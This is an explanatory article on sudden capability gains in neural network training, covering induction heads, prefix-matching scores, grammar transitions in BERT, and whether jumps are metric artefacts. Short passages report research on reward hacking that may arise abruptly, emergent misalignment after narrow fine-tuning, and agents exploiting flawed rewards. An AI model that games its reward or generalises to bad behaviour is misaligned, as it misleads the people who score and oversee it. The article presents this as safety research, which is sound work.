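# Sudden capability gains during neural network training: what causes them, how they depend on depth, and whether they can be predicted

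## What a sudden gain in training is, and how a model copies

A sudden capability gain is a fast improvement in what a neural network can do, after a longer stretch of training in which the same ability hardly improved. Researchers have recorded such gains in small networks that learn arithmetic and in large language models. The best-known case is copying. Early in training, a language model predicts a repeated phrase no better than a new one, but it then becomes good at continuing the repetition within a short part of the run. Papers often call these gains "phase changes" or "phase transitions". In physics, a phase transition must meet conditions that few of these papers test, so "transition" is a safer word for any sudden change in a network's loss or abilities during training.

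### How a network trains

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is the search for weights that make the function useful. A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss measures how poor these predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so if it spread its probability evenly, its loss would be ln 50,257, or about 10.8. If it gave the right token a probability of one half, the loss on that token would be about 0.69.

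Gradient descent lowers the loss through many small corrections, called training steps. The gradient lists a slope for each weight, which is how much the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each step moves every weight a little against its slope, using a set of text passages called a batch. The context is the text a model has available when it makes a prediction. One setting in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) used 16 passages of 1,024 tokens per step, or 16,384 tokens, so a run of a billion tokens would take about 61,000 steps.

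A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through a run, which researchers can test later as if it were a finished model. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights. Repeating a run with only the seed changed is worth the extra computation because it lets researchers distinguish the properties of a training set-up from the accidents of one run, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into how trained networks work internally.

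### Plateaus and cliffs

In an ordinary training run, the loss falls smoothly, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. In a transition, the loss on some task, such as predicting the second half of a repeated sequence, stays close to the level of guessing for thousands of steps (the plateau). It then falls steeply over comparatively few steps (the cliff) and levels out again. On a graph of accuracy, the cliff appears as a steep rise.

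The curve for one task can change abruptly with no visible effect on the model's total loss, because the total is an average over every kind of token in the training text. Copying is unusual because it affects enough tokens to cause a small bump in a language model's total loss.

How sudden a gain looks depends partly on the graph. On a logarithmic time axis, the stretch from step 10,000 to step 20,000 is only as wide as the stretch from 100 to 200, so late changes look sharper than on an ordinary axis. The spacing of checkpoints also matters. Aoyama and colleagues saved 30 per run, close together at the start and 100 million tokens apart at the end. If a change happens entirely between two checkpoints, the graph shows a straight jump whether the change was abrupt or fairly gradual. The unit on the axis can also affect whether learning appears earlier or later. With larger batches, Aoyama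 and colleagues' models learned to copy after fewer steps but more tokens.

### Training time, data and model size

People describe gains as "sudden" with respect to training time, amount of data, or model size. For training time, researchers compare earlier and later states of a single network, and the jump in copying is of this kind. For data, they train separate networks on data sets of different sizes and compare the finished networks. For model size, they compare finished networks with different numbers of weights. Barez and colleagues describe abrupt changes in task performance over both training and model scale.

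A language model often goes through its training text only once, so training time and amount of data increase together and are easy to confuse. Experiments that repeat the same small data set thousands of times separate the two, because training time increases while the amount of data stays fixed. An ability that appears late in such a run cannot be due to new examples.

A network's size stays fixed during an ordinary training run, so a jump in ability with model size is a difference between separate runs. A sudden change during training could still cause it. If large models reach that change before their runs end and small models do not, the ability will seem to appear suddenly with size when the finished models are compared. But a jump with training time or with model size can occur without the other. Copying appears abruptly during training in models of very different sizes, provided that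 they have at least two layers, and Aoyama and colleagues found no detectable effect of model size on when it appears.

People outside the field care about sudden gains mainly because of safety testing. A developer who tests a model at one checkpoint and then continues training can miss an ability that appears before the next, so Barez and colleagues conclude that tests on intermediate checkpoints give only limited assurance about the final model. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) had already raised the worry that dangerous behaviour could emerge abruptly. Their example was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its trainers score it. Researchers who study finished runs face a milder form of the same problem. The developers of OLMo, a family of openly released models, provide a checkpoint for every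 1,000 steps, but the earliest comes after 4 billion tokens of training. Aoyama and colleagues think the copying transition was probably over by then. Copying itself is harmless, and its sudden arrival does not prove that dangerous abilities arrive in the same way. Researchers study copying because they know, at least in small models, which parts of the network do it.

### Layers and attention heads

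Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for every position in the text, and sends these vectors through a stack of layers in sequence. The number of layers is the network's depth. Each layer reads the vectors and adds its own results to them. Leaving out some rescaling, the calculation in layer $\ell$ is

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

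where $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the vectors that come out of the layer before. Because a layer adds to the vectors and does not replace them, later layers can read what an earlier layer wrote. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part works on each position separately. Only the attention part moves information between positions, and many small experimental models have no MLPs at all.

The attention part consists of several attention heads that work side by side. From the vector at each position a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query at position $t$, compared with the key at position $t'$, determines how much weight the head gives to $t'$:

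$$A_{t,t'} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_{t'}/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{s \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The sum runs over position $t$ and the positions before it, because a model that predicts the next token must not use later text. The weights therefore add up to 1. With four positions, if one comparison comes to 5 and the other three to 0, the matching position receives a weight of 0.98. The head then averages the values using these weights and adds a transformed version of the result to the vector at position $t$. "Attending" to a position means only giving it a large weight.

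### How two heads copy

When a model reads the sequence A B C A, where each letter stands for any token, B is a sensible guess for the fifth token because B followed A the first time. In small models, two attention heads in different layers together produce this guess. Olsson and colleagues call them a previous-token head and an induction head.

The previous-token head is in the first layer. At every position, it attends to the position just before and adds information about that position's token to the current vector. After the first layer, the vector at position 2 contains its own token, B, and the information that A came before it. The vector at position 3 contains C and the information that B came before it, and the vector at position 4 contains A and the information that C came before it.

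The induction head sits in the second layer. At position 4 its query comes from the token there, A, while its keys come from the marks. Only position 2 has the mark A, so nearly all the weight goes to position 2. The value at position 2 comes from that position's own token, B, and the output of the head raises the model's score for B as the next token. (The technical name for this score, from which the model computes its probability, is a logit.)

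| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A |
| Mark from the previous-token head | none | A | B | C |
| Weight from position 4 in the induction head | near 0 | near 1 | near 0 | near 0 |

If B comes next, the same operation at position 5 predicts C, so the circuit can reproduce a whole passage one token at a time. Olsson and colleagues give the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where induction heads make "sat on the mat" a more likely continuation. The rule does not depend on which tokens A and B are. A model that had only memorised common word pairs could continue a familiar phrase, but it would fail on two tokens that never appeared side by side in its training text. This copying is a simple form of in-context learning, in which a model uses earlier text in its input to predict later text better, without changing its weights.

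The second head cannot work alone. Given the query A, it could find position 1, which holds A, but that position has no information about B because in a language model information passes only from earlier positions to later ones. Position 2 holds B, but without the mark, nothing in its vector shows that an A came before it. An ordinary head computes each weight from the vectors at just two positions, so an earlier layer must already have combined the two facts in one vector. Theorists have since proved that one layer is too few unless it is extremely wide.

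Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, checked this account in a replication that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. In two-layer models without MLPs, he replaced a head's attention scores with idealised ones and measured how much of the increase in loss from removing the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, always attending to the preceding token avoided 99% of the increase. For the induction head, attending to exact matches and to the first token of the text avoided about 65%, and including matches on two tokens in a row avoided another 10%. This leaves about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained. Some of that may be approximate matching, since the replication also found that the head copies tokens similar in meaning.

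In deeper models, the two heads can be in any two layers, as long as one comes before the other. Olsson and colleagues found that most induction heads in their 24-layer and 40-layer models were in the first half of the layers. Describing the mechanism as one pair of heads is also too simple for models of that size. According to Barez and colleagues, more recent analyses treat induction heads as parts of larger circuits spread over several layers.

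### The prefix-matching score

To find induction heads in a model with hundreds of heads, researchers use a test that needs no inspection of the weights. They feed the model a sequence of random tokens, repeat it, and measure how much weight each head gives to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one. Random tokens matter here, because on ordinary text a head could score well by attending to likely-looking words. For a sequence of $n$ tokens repeated once, Aoyama and colleagues define the prefix-matching score of a head as

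$$\mathrm{PS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\,i-(n-1)}$$

For A B C A B C, $n$ is 3, and the score is the average of three weights: from position 4 to position 2, from 5 to 3, and from 6 to 4. A perfect induction head scores 1. A head that spreads its weight evenly over all available positions scores 0.21 on this sequence but only 0.014 when $n$ is 50, the length Aoyama and colleagues normally use, so longer sequences separate real matching from chance much better. The original version of the test, in Olsson and colleagues, uses 25 random tokens that appear four times in a row. Their description of the method mistakenly uses "preceded" instead of "followed", but their definition makes clear that the head attends to the token that would come next if the pattern repeated.

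A high prefix-matching score shows where a head attends, but not what it does with the token it finds. Olsson and colleagues therefore also require copying, meaning that the head's output raises the logit of the attended token, and they measure it on a scale from −1 to 1. The two scores can differ widely. In their 40-layer model, one head that helps translate between English, French and German scores 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. They suspect that later layers process its output further before it becomes a prediction. Heads fall along a continuum with no natural cut-off, though some score far above chance.

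Both scores measure single heads. The whole model can be tested by measuring its accuracy, which is how often its top prediction in the repeated half is correct. In a sample run from Aoyama and colleagues, accuracy rose slightly later than the prefix-matching score, partly because accuracy doesn't change when the correct token climbs from last place to second in the model's ranking of the vocabulary.

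## Sudden changes observed in language models

Much of what researchers know about sudden gains in language models comes from checkpoints saved during training. In the best-known early study, Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, with one run per model. The models date from 2022 or earlier, so the results are dated as evidence about current systems. They still matter because later papers keep extending or disputing the same measurements.

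### The bump in the loss curve

The 34 models included small transformers of one to six layers, some with MLPs and some without, and a larger series running from 13 million to 13 billion weights. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing two places in the text:

$$\text{score} = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

Here $L_{500}$ and $L_{50}$ are the average losses on the 500th and 50th tokens of a passage. A model that makes good use of the extra 450 tokens has a lower loss at the later position, so the score is negative. (The paper uses the opposite sign in places, but only the size of the gap matters here.) Early in training the gap was under 0.15 nats, the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms. It then widened quickly to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. A gap of 0.4 nats means that, on a geometric average, the model assigns the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability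 at position 500 as at position 50.

Olsson and colleagues date this change to between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which was 1–2% of the way through training for their large models, though their notes on the small models give 1 to 3 billion. In the same window, heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared, and the total loss fell faster for a while before flattening out again. This bump was the only part of training in which the fall in the loss sped up instead of slowing down. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

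The change in individual predictions looks like copying. Olsson and colleagues compared models from the start and the end of the window on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, which repeats the name "Dursley". The models became much better at finishing the word "Dursleys" once it had already appeared. But they became worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had already followed "Mrs" twice and the models now predicted it again. So the sudden gain came with some new errors, which are not visible in the average loss.

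Oddly, the score stays flat after the bump and ends up nearly the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion weights, although the large model predicts better at every position. Olsson and colleagues found that most of the large models' advantage arises within the first ten tokens of a passage. Over the rest of the passage, models of all sizes improve by a similar amount. Reducing the loss by another 0.4 nats is probably harder when it is already low, so a constant score doesn't show that the same mechanism is still producing it.

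One possible explanation for the bump is a change in the training settings. In the small models, weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) was reduced at about 5 billion tokens, after the transition was over. The learning-rate warm-up, during which the training steps grow to their full size, is harder to rule out because it lasted for the first 1.5 billion tokens and overlapped with the small models' window. Olsson and colleagues don't think it set off the transition, and the absence of a bump in one-layer models supports them, but the warm-up may still have affected when the transition happened. The transition looked the same when they trained some of the small models on a different data set, made up only of books.

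### How strong the case for induction heads was

Olsson and colleagues had a larger claim in mind than copying. They proposed that induction heads, or close relatives of them, produce most of the in-context learning in transformers of any size. They also graded their own evidence for this, which is unusual and useful:

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
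| Induction heads produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The causal grades rest mainly on ablation, which is removing one head from a trained model and measuring how much worse the model performs. In the small models without MLPs, induction heads produced nearly all of the in-context learning from the start of the transition to the end of training. Changing the architecture to make copying easier also made the gain appear earlier in two-layer models. The ablations are harder to interpret in the models with MLPs, because part of the effect may come from attention and MLP layers working together. Ablation can also understate a head's importance if another head does the same job.

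No ablations were done on the full-scale models. The evidence for them is the resemblance between their curves and those of the small models, plus a few examples of induction heads doing more than literal copying. One head in the 40-layer model was tested on lines that pair a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, each followed by a number for the type of pair. When the number was due, the head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type, even when their words differed. This makes the larger claim plausible, but a few hand-picked heads can't show what produces most of the in-context learning in a model with more than a thousand heads.

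Olsson and colleagues also described a rival explanation. The bump may be the moment when a model first learns to combine heads in different layers, as induction heads require. Many other useful combinations might then form at the same time, and induction heads would be only the ones researchers knew how to find. Larger models have more heads and so more room for such combinations.

### Which heads do few-shot learning

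Later work suggests that this caution was justified, at least for few-shot learning, which is what most people mean by in-context learning. In few-shot learning, the prompt contains several worked examples of a task, and the model must apply the pattern to a new case. Olsson and colleagues had deliberately chosen a broader measure, the loss at different positions, assuming that it correlates with few-shot learning on average.

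Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output contains a compact representation of the task in the prompt. To find the function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts that paired example inputs with their right answers. They then shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task, inserted the head's average output into the model, and measured how much this raised the model's score for the right answer. If the score rose, the head's output must carry information about the task.

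The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score hardly overlap. In seven of the 12 models no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was between 5% and 15%. The two scores are still correlated, and in most models function vector heads rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Ablating the strongest induction heads therefore also removes some heads that partly encode the task.

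Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran the ablations twice, the second time keeping any head that also ranked in the top group of the other kind. Each prompt had ten worked examples, and they averaged accuracy over 19 tasks. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads while keeping the top function vector heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads lowered accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two ablations grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

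The order reversed on the older measure, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads reduced the gap more than removing function vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. Both groups can therefore be right about what they measured. However, in the smallest models, Yin and Steinhardt saw no clear effect of either kind of head on the gap, whereas Olsson and colleagues had found large effects in their own small models. The two groups removed heads in different ways and from different architectures, which may explain the conflict, but nobody has shown this.

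The two abilities also develop at different speeds. In seven models from Pythia, a family of openly released models with saved checkpoints, induction heads appeared sharply at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising slowly long afterwards. Copying therefore emerges suddenly, along with the use of distant text to lower the loss, while few-shot learning develops gradually.

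Many of the heads that became function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed from function vector heads to induction heads. They suspect that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function vector mechanism, but this doesn't explain the function vector heads that never had a high induction score. They also considered whether the heads that seem to change are doing both jobs, with the induction score falling only because attention spreads over more positions. This explanation is hard to square with their finding that heads with no significant induction score were also important for few-shot learning.

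### Grammar in BERT

Abilities other than copying can also appear suddenly. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found two consecutive transitions in BERT, an early language model from Google. Unlike the models discussed so far, BERT is trained with 15% of the tokens masked and predicts them from the text on both sides.

Chen and colleagues trained three seeds of a 12-layer BERT and tracked whether its attention followed grammar, as well as its grammatical ability. For the first measure, they picked the best attention head for each type of grammatical relation and counted how often these heads pointed to the right word. In "she read old letters", for example, "old" depends on "letters", and a head that specialises in adjectives might link the two. For the second, they used BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable. The model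 passes if it gives that sentence the higher score, so guessing yields 50%.

To date a sudden change in some measurement $f$, they looked for the point of greatest acceleration:

$$\mathrm{break}(f,\Delta) = \arg\max_t \; [f(t+\Delta)-f(t)] - [f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]$$

If a score goes from 20 to 21 and then to 60 at three equally spaced checkpoints, the expression equals 39 − 1 = 38 at the middle checkpoint. The formula selects the checkpoint where this number is largest.

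In all three seeds, the loss dropped steeply between 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Attention began to follow grammar at the start of the drop, and this pattern quickly became strong and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and accuracy on BLiMP rose sharply only after this internal structure had formed.

The order alone doesn't show that the ability needs the structure. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened during training by adding a term to the loss:

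$$L = L_{\text{masked words}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(i,j)$$

The set $D(i)$ holds the words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is large when some head attends strongly between the two. A positive $\lambda$ penalises grammar-following attention and a negative one rewards it. After 100,000 steps the averages over three seeds were:

| Training | Loss on masked words | BLiMP accuracy |
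|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Grammar-following attention rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 |

With the penalty in place for the whole run, neither sudden rise appeared, and the model ended up worse at grammar. This is much better evidence than the timing of the two rises alone. But Chen and colleagues' claim that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability is slightly too strong. An accuracy of 0.67 is well above chance, and they say that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it needs. The penalty also discourages attention to nearby words in general, because words that depend on each other are often close together, and this may cause some of the damage.

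When Chen and colleagues rewarded the structure, the loss improved early on but ended up much worse, and the model got no better at grammar. Across ordinary runs that differed only in their seed, models whose attention followed grammar more closely were no better at grammar either. The structure may only need to reach some minimum level, with no benefit beyond it. Consistent with this, in the runs that rewarded the structure, grammatical ability began to rise sharply before the attention scores had levelled off.

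The brief penalty gave the most surprising result. When Chen and colleagues suppressed the structure from the beginning, the loss showed an earlier break at around 6,000 steps, which they attribute to a competing strategy. Lifting the penalty before that point made the later transition larger and made it happen sooner. Lifting it in the middle of the earlier break produced the worst models on every measure, and with much longer suppression the structure never appeared suddenly. The small improvement in the last row of the table deserves little weight because Chen and colleagues picked 3,000 steps for giving the lowest loss at 100,000, and the advantage stopped being significant in longer runs.

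### The fit to human reading

The transitions in copying and grammar may also affect how closely a language model resembles a human reader. People tend to read a word more slowly when it is hard to predict. Psycholinguists call this unpredictability surprisal and can measure it as a language model's loss on the word. They then fit two statistical models to reading times, one that includes surprisal and one that doesn't. The gain in log-likelihood from including surprisal measures how much the language model's predictions help to explain human reading.

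This gain stops growing before the language model stops improving. In the Pythia models, the fit to reading times is best at around 2 billion tokens and then stalls or gets worse, even though the loss continues to fall. Earlier researchers thought the turning point depended on the number of tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, suspected instead that it comes when specialised heads form, and that this happens to be at about 2 billion tokens in Pythia.

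They distinguished the two ideas by training small models in which the heads formed far earlier. In the models they later examined head by head, the transition came at around 64 million tokens. If 2 billion tokens were the decisive number, these models should have kept becoming more humanlike long after the transition. Instead, the fit peaked close to the transition on three of the four collections of reading times, and this held for transitions at points in training spread over three orders of magnitude. The fourth, MECO, didn't follow the pattern. It has known errors, some of which others have corrected, but Aoyama and Wilcox can't say whether errors explain the exception.

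Aoyama and Wilcox tested whether the new heads themselves worsen the fit to reading times and found no consistent evidence that they do. They switched off one head at a time and correlated the effect on the fit with how strongly each head copied or followed grammar. Repeating this over five models, five checkpoints, four collections of reading times and both kinds of score gave 200 correlations. None remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests, and the direction of the effect tended to be opposite in Pythia and in their own models. In their first example, the smallest Pythia model at 2 billion tokens with one collection of reading times, the correlation with copying was 0.7, so testing only that model and checkpoint would have given a clear but probably wrong answer.

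Suppressing the heads during training worked better, but only partly. Aoyama and Wilcox used Chen and colleagues' penalty on grammar-following attention and built a similar one against copying. In two-layer models, the grammar penalty generally produced a better final fit to human reading than ordinary training did. With the stronger setting, the fit on one collection kept improving past the point where it normally starts to decline. The copying penalty gave mixed results and worsened the fit on MECO at both strengths. One-layer models can't form ordinary induction heads, yet their fit began to decline at about the same time as that of two-layer models, which suggests that copying isn't the main cause. The fit of a model with no attention layers didn't decline. A single attention layer can follow grammar to some extent, so grammar-following attention is the more likely cause. But many of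 the penalised models still became less humanlike with further training, so either the penalties left part of the transition intact or something else contributes.

### Changes during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

All of these transitions occurred in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from ordinary text. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on a smaller, selected data set. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Sudden changes also occur in these later stages, where they involve more worrying behaviour.

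One example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad answers, such as harmful medical advice, may begin to behave badly on unrelated subjects too. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reduced the fine-tuning to a very small set of added weights to study it closely. The direction these weights learned turned sharply within a short part of the run, and the paper linked this turn to a change in behaviour. *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (Arnold and Lörch, 2025) tracked the whole distribution of a model's answers during fine-tuning and used another language model to judge aspects such as alignment and verbosity. The behaviour changed after the size of the gradient had peaked, so someone who watched only the gradient would have placed the transition too early.

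In reinforcement learning, the typical curve is a long stretch of almost no reward followed by a rapid climb. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun et al., 2025) reported this pattern for programming problems that the starting model had failed to solve even in many attempts. The plateau is partly due to how the reward works. If only a fully correct program earns a reward and every attempt fails, all attempts earn the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. Once a few succeed, training makes similar attempts more frequent, which leads to more successes. Sun and colleagues got past the plateau partly by starting with a reward that gave credit for partial success. Their title uses "grokking" loosely, since the term usually refers to a network that starts to perform well on new examples long after it has mastered its training examples.

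Earlier work had already raised the concern that reward hacking might appear suddenly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in simulated settings such as traffic control, using rewards that only approximated what the designers wanted. They found capability thresholds at which the agents' behaviour changed qualitatively, with the flawed reward rising while performance on the real goal fell sharply. These agents weren't language models, and much of the comparison was between agents of different capability. The results are therefore a reason to look for sudden reward hacking within a single language model training run, but they don't show that it occurs there.

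### What watching a run cannot settle

Sparse checkpoints limit how precisely a transition can be dated. Olsson and colleagues saved their small models every 50 steps, or roughly every 50 million tokens, so a window of 2 billion tokens contains about 40 measurements. They saved the full-scale models only when the number of steps had doubled. One checkpoint came at 2.15 billion tokens, and for all but the two largest models the next ones came at about 4.3 and 8.6 billion, so only one falls between 2.5 and 5 billion. The full-scale models' curves are compatible with an abrupt change in that window, but they are too sparse to determine how abrupt it was, or whether the heads or the better predictions came first. The date of step 16,000 for function vector heads is also imprecise, because Yin and Steinhardt examined only eight checkpoints per model.

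Averages can also hide transitions altogether. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that a smooth loss curve may be the sum of many abrupt drops at different times. Their method follows individual examples and separates the directions in which the weights move. Between two checkpoints with weights $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+1}$, the change in the loss on an example $x$ that comes from movement along a direction $b$ is approximately

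$$\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle \, \langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

This is the slope of the loss in that direction multiplied by the distance travelled (the full method adds a correction for curvature). Kangaslahti and colleagues add up these changes over the run and group examples whose curves have the same shape. In a model that learned to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by ordinary loss separated them only by digit position, while grouping by direction also picked out those that require carrying a digit. This is good evidence of a distinct skill that wasn't visible in the loss curve. It is less certain that the skill arrived abruptly, because Kangaslahti and colleagues date each change with the same acceleration formula as Chen and colleagues, which gives a date for any curve, even a gradual one.

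Other evidence suggests that some abilities improve gradually during training. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) examined tasks on which finished models seem to jump in ability once they are large enough. Over the course of training, performance on these tasks fluctuated a lot but followed a smooth upward trend. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports a sudden shift from fragments to whole words that the loss curve doesn't show. However, this result comes from one model with only 3.6 million weights, trained on a small text to write like Shakespeare letter by letter, so it can at most suggest where to look for hidden transitions.

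Olsson and colleagues trained each model once and used the same examples in the same order for every model on a given data set, so their many matching curves are less independent than they appear. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers often describe a mechanism from one checkpoint of one model without knowing whether another seed would have produced it. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that the problem is worst near the threshold at which an ability appears, where chance differences between runs lead to separate clusters of behaviour with different internal mechanisms.

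Even perfect records of many runs would not establish cause, because two things that always appear together may both depend on a third, such as the ability to combine heads across layers. Removing a head from a finished model provides only limited evidence. As Chen and colleagues point out, a network can break down when it loses a part because the remaining parts have come to rely on it, even if the network could have learned the same ability without it. Interfering during training is a better test. To test Yin and Steinhardt's idea that induction heads are a stepping stone to function vector heads, one could prevent induction heads from forming and see whether function vector heads still appear. Aoyama and Wilcox's penalty on copying provides part of the method, since it keeps prefix-matching scores near zero. However, they used it only on two-layer models, and Yin and Steinhardt suspect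 that even the six-layer Pythia model may be too small for function vector heads to develop.

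## Which jumps remain when the measure is changed

A measure of a model can jump even when the model improves gradually, or stay smooth when parts of the model's behaviour change abruptly. So it is worth checking whether a jump also appears under a different measure before asking what causes it.

### How a metric can produce a jump

The argument that sudden gains come from the choice of metric was first made about gains that appear as models get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody can predict it just by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

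Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets credit only if all ten are right. This metric is exact match. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets credit with probability $p^{10}$:

| Chance of getting each token right | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting all ten right | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Average number of wrong tokens | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

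At $p = 0.5$ the exact-match rate is only 0.001. The per-token improvement from 0.5 to 0.8 adds about 0.11 to that rate, while the smaller one from 0.8 to 0.99 adds 0.80. On a test with 100 questions, the model at 0.5 would score zero about nine times out of ten, so the ability would seem to be absent.

Schaeffer and colleagues combined this with the observation that the average loss falls smoothly as models grow. For a model with $N$ weights and an answer of $m$ tokens, they write

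$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad p = e^{-L(N)}, \qquad \text{exact match} \approx p^m = e^{-mL(N)}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is negative. If every tenfold increase in size halves the loss, from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, then exact match on ten tokens goes from 0.0003 to 0.02, 0.14 and 0.37. The assumption that tokens are independent is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. In arithmetic, one mistake in carrying can spoil several digits. Mistakes that come together leave more answers fully correct than the formula predicts, so real curves should be somewhat less steep.

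Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion weights. The models had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy jumped with model size. The jump disappeared when they scored the same outputs by how many tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct them. When they kept accuracy as the metric but generated more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. This second result is harder to dispute because it shows that the small models could already do the task occasionally.

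Their broader evidence comes from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability. With two options, raising that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, here the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right option, only falls from 0.26 to 0.24. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. The 92% is hard to interpret, though, without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics.

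The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes that the claimed abilities "evaporate" and objects to the rule that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps automatically. The rule counts a jump only if the range of a model family's scores is more than 100 times the typical step between neighbouring model sizes. This is very strict. A family with accuracies of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 60% has a ratio of only 59, although most people would call its last step a jump. The 92% figure avoids this problem because it comes from abilities that a researcher labelled by hand.

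*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. Part of the dispute is about which measure matters. For someone who needs a fully correct sum, nine right digits out of ten are useless, so the ability does arrive late and fast. The smooth loss makes its arrival easier to predict, but no less sudden in practice. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities are artefacts, not that language models can't have them.

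### From model size to training time

These cases all compare finished models of different sizes, but the arithmetic of exact match also applies to the checkpoints of a single run, since it doesn't matter why $p$ rises. If a model's per-token accuracy improves steadily over training, its exact-match score will stay near zero for a long time and then climb steeply. Small test sets can also hide early progress at any checkpoint.

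The other half of the argument assumes that the underlying loss falls smoothly. That is reasonable for average loss across model sizes, but a reported plateau in the loss during a training run calls the assumption into question.

A logarithmic axis can also make gradual growth look sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues' own example looks sharp on a graph with a logarithmic axis for model size, and plotting training steps this way can even create a false plateau. For example, an ability that follows $1 - e^{-t/10{,}000}$ after $t$ steps grows fastest at the very first step and then ever more slowly. It reaches 1% at step 100, 10% at step 1,000, 63% at step 10,000 and 95% at step 30,000. This curve has no early plateau on an ordinary axis, but on a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1, it is nearly flat for more than half the width of the graph and then rises steeply.

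A linear axis, by contrast, compresses early changes. In a run of 143,000 steps, a rise from step 500 to step 2,000 takes about 1% of the width and looks like a vertical line, whereas on a logarithmic axis it takes about 12%. It is safer to compare the number of steps in the rise with the number in the plateau before it.

### Four measures of copying

The jump in copying largely remains when the metric is changed. Aoyama and colleagues tracked four measures during one run of a model with 125 million weights: the prefix-matching score, accuracy, a score for how much a head raises the logit of the right token, and the average rank of the right token in the vocabulary.

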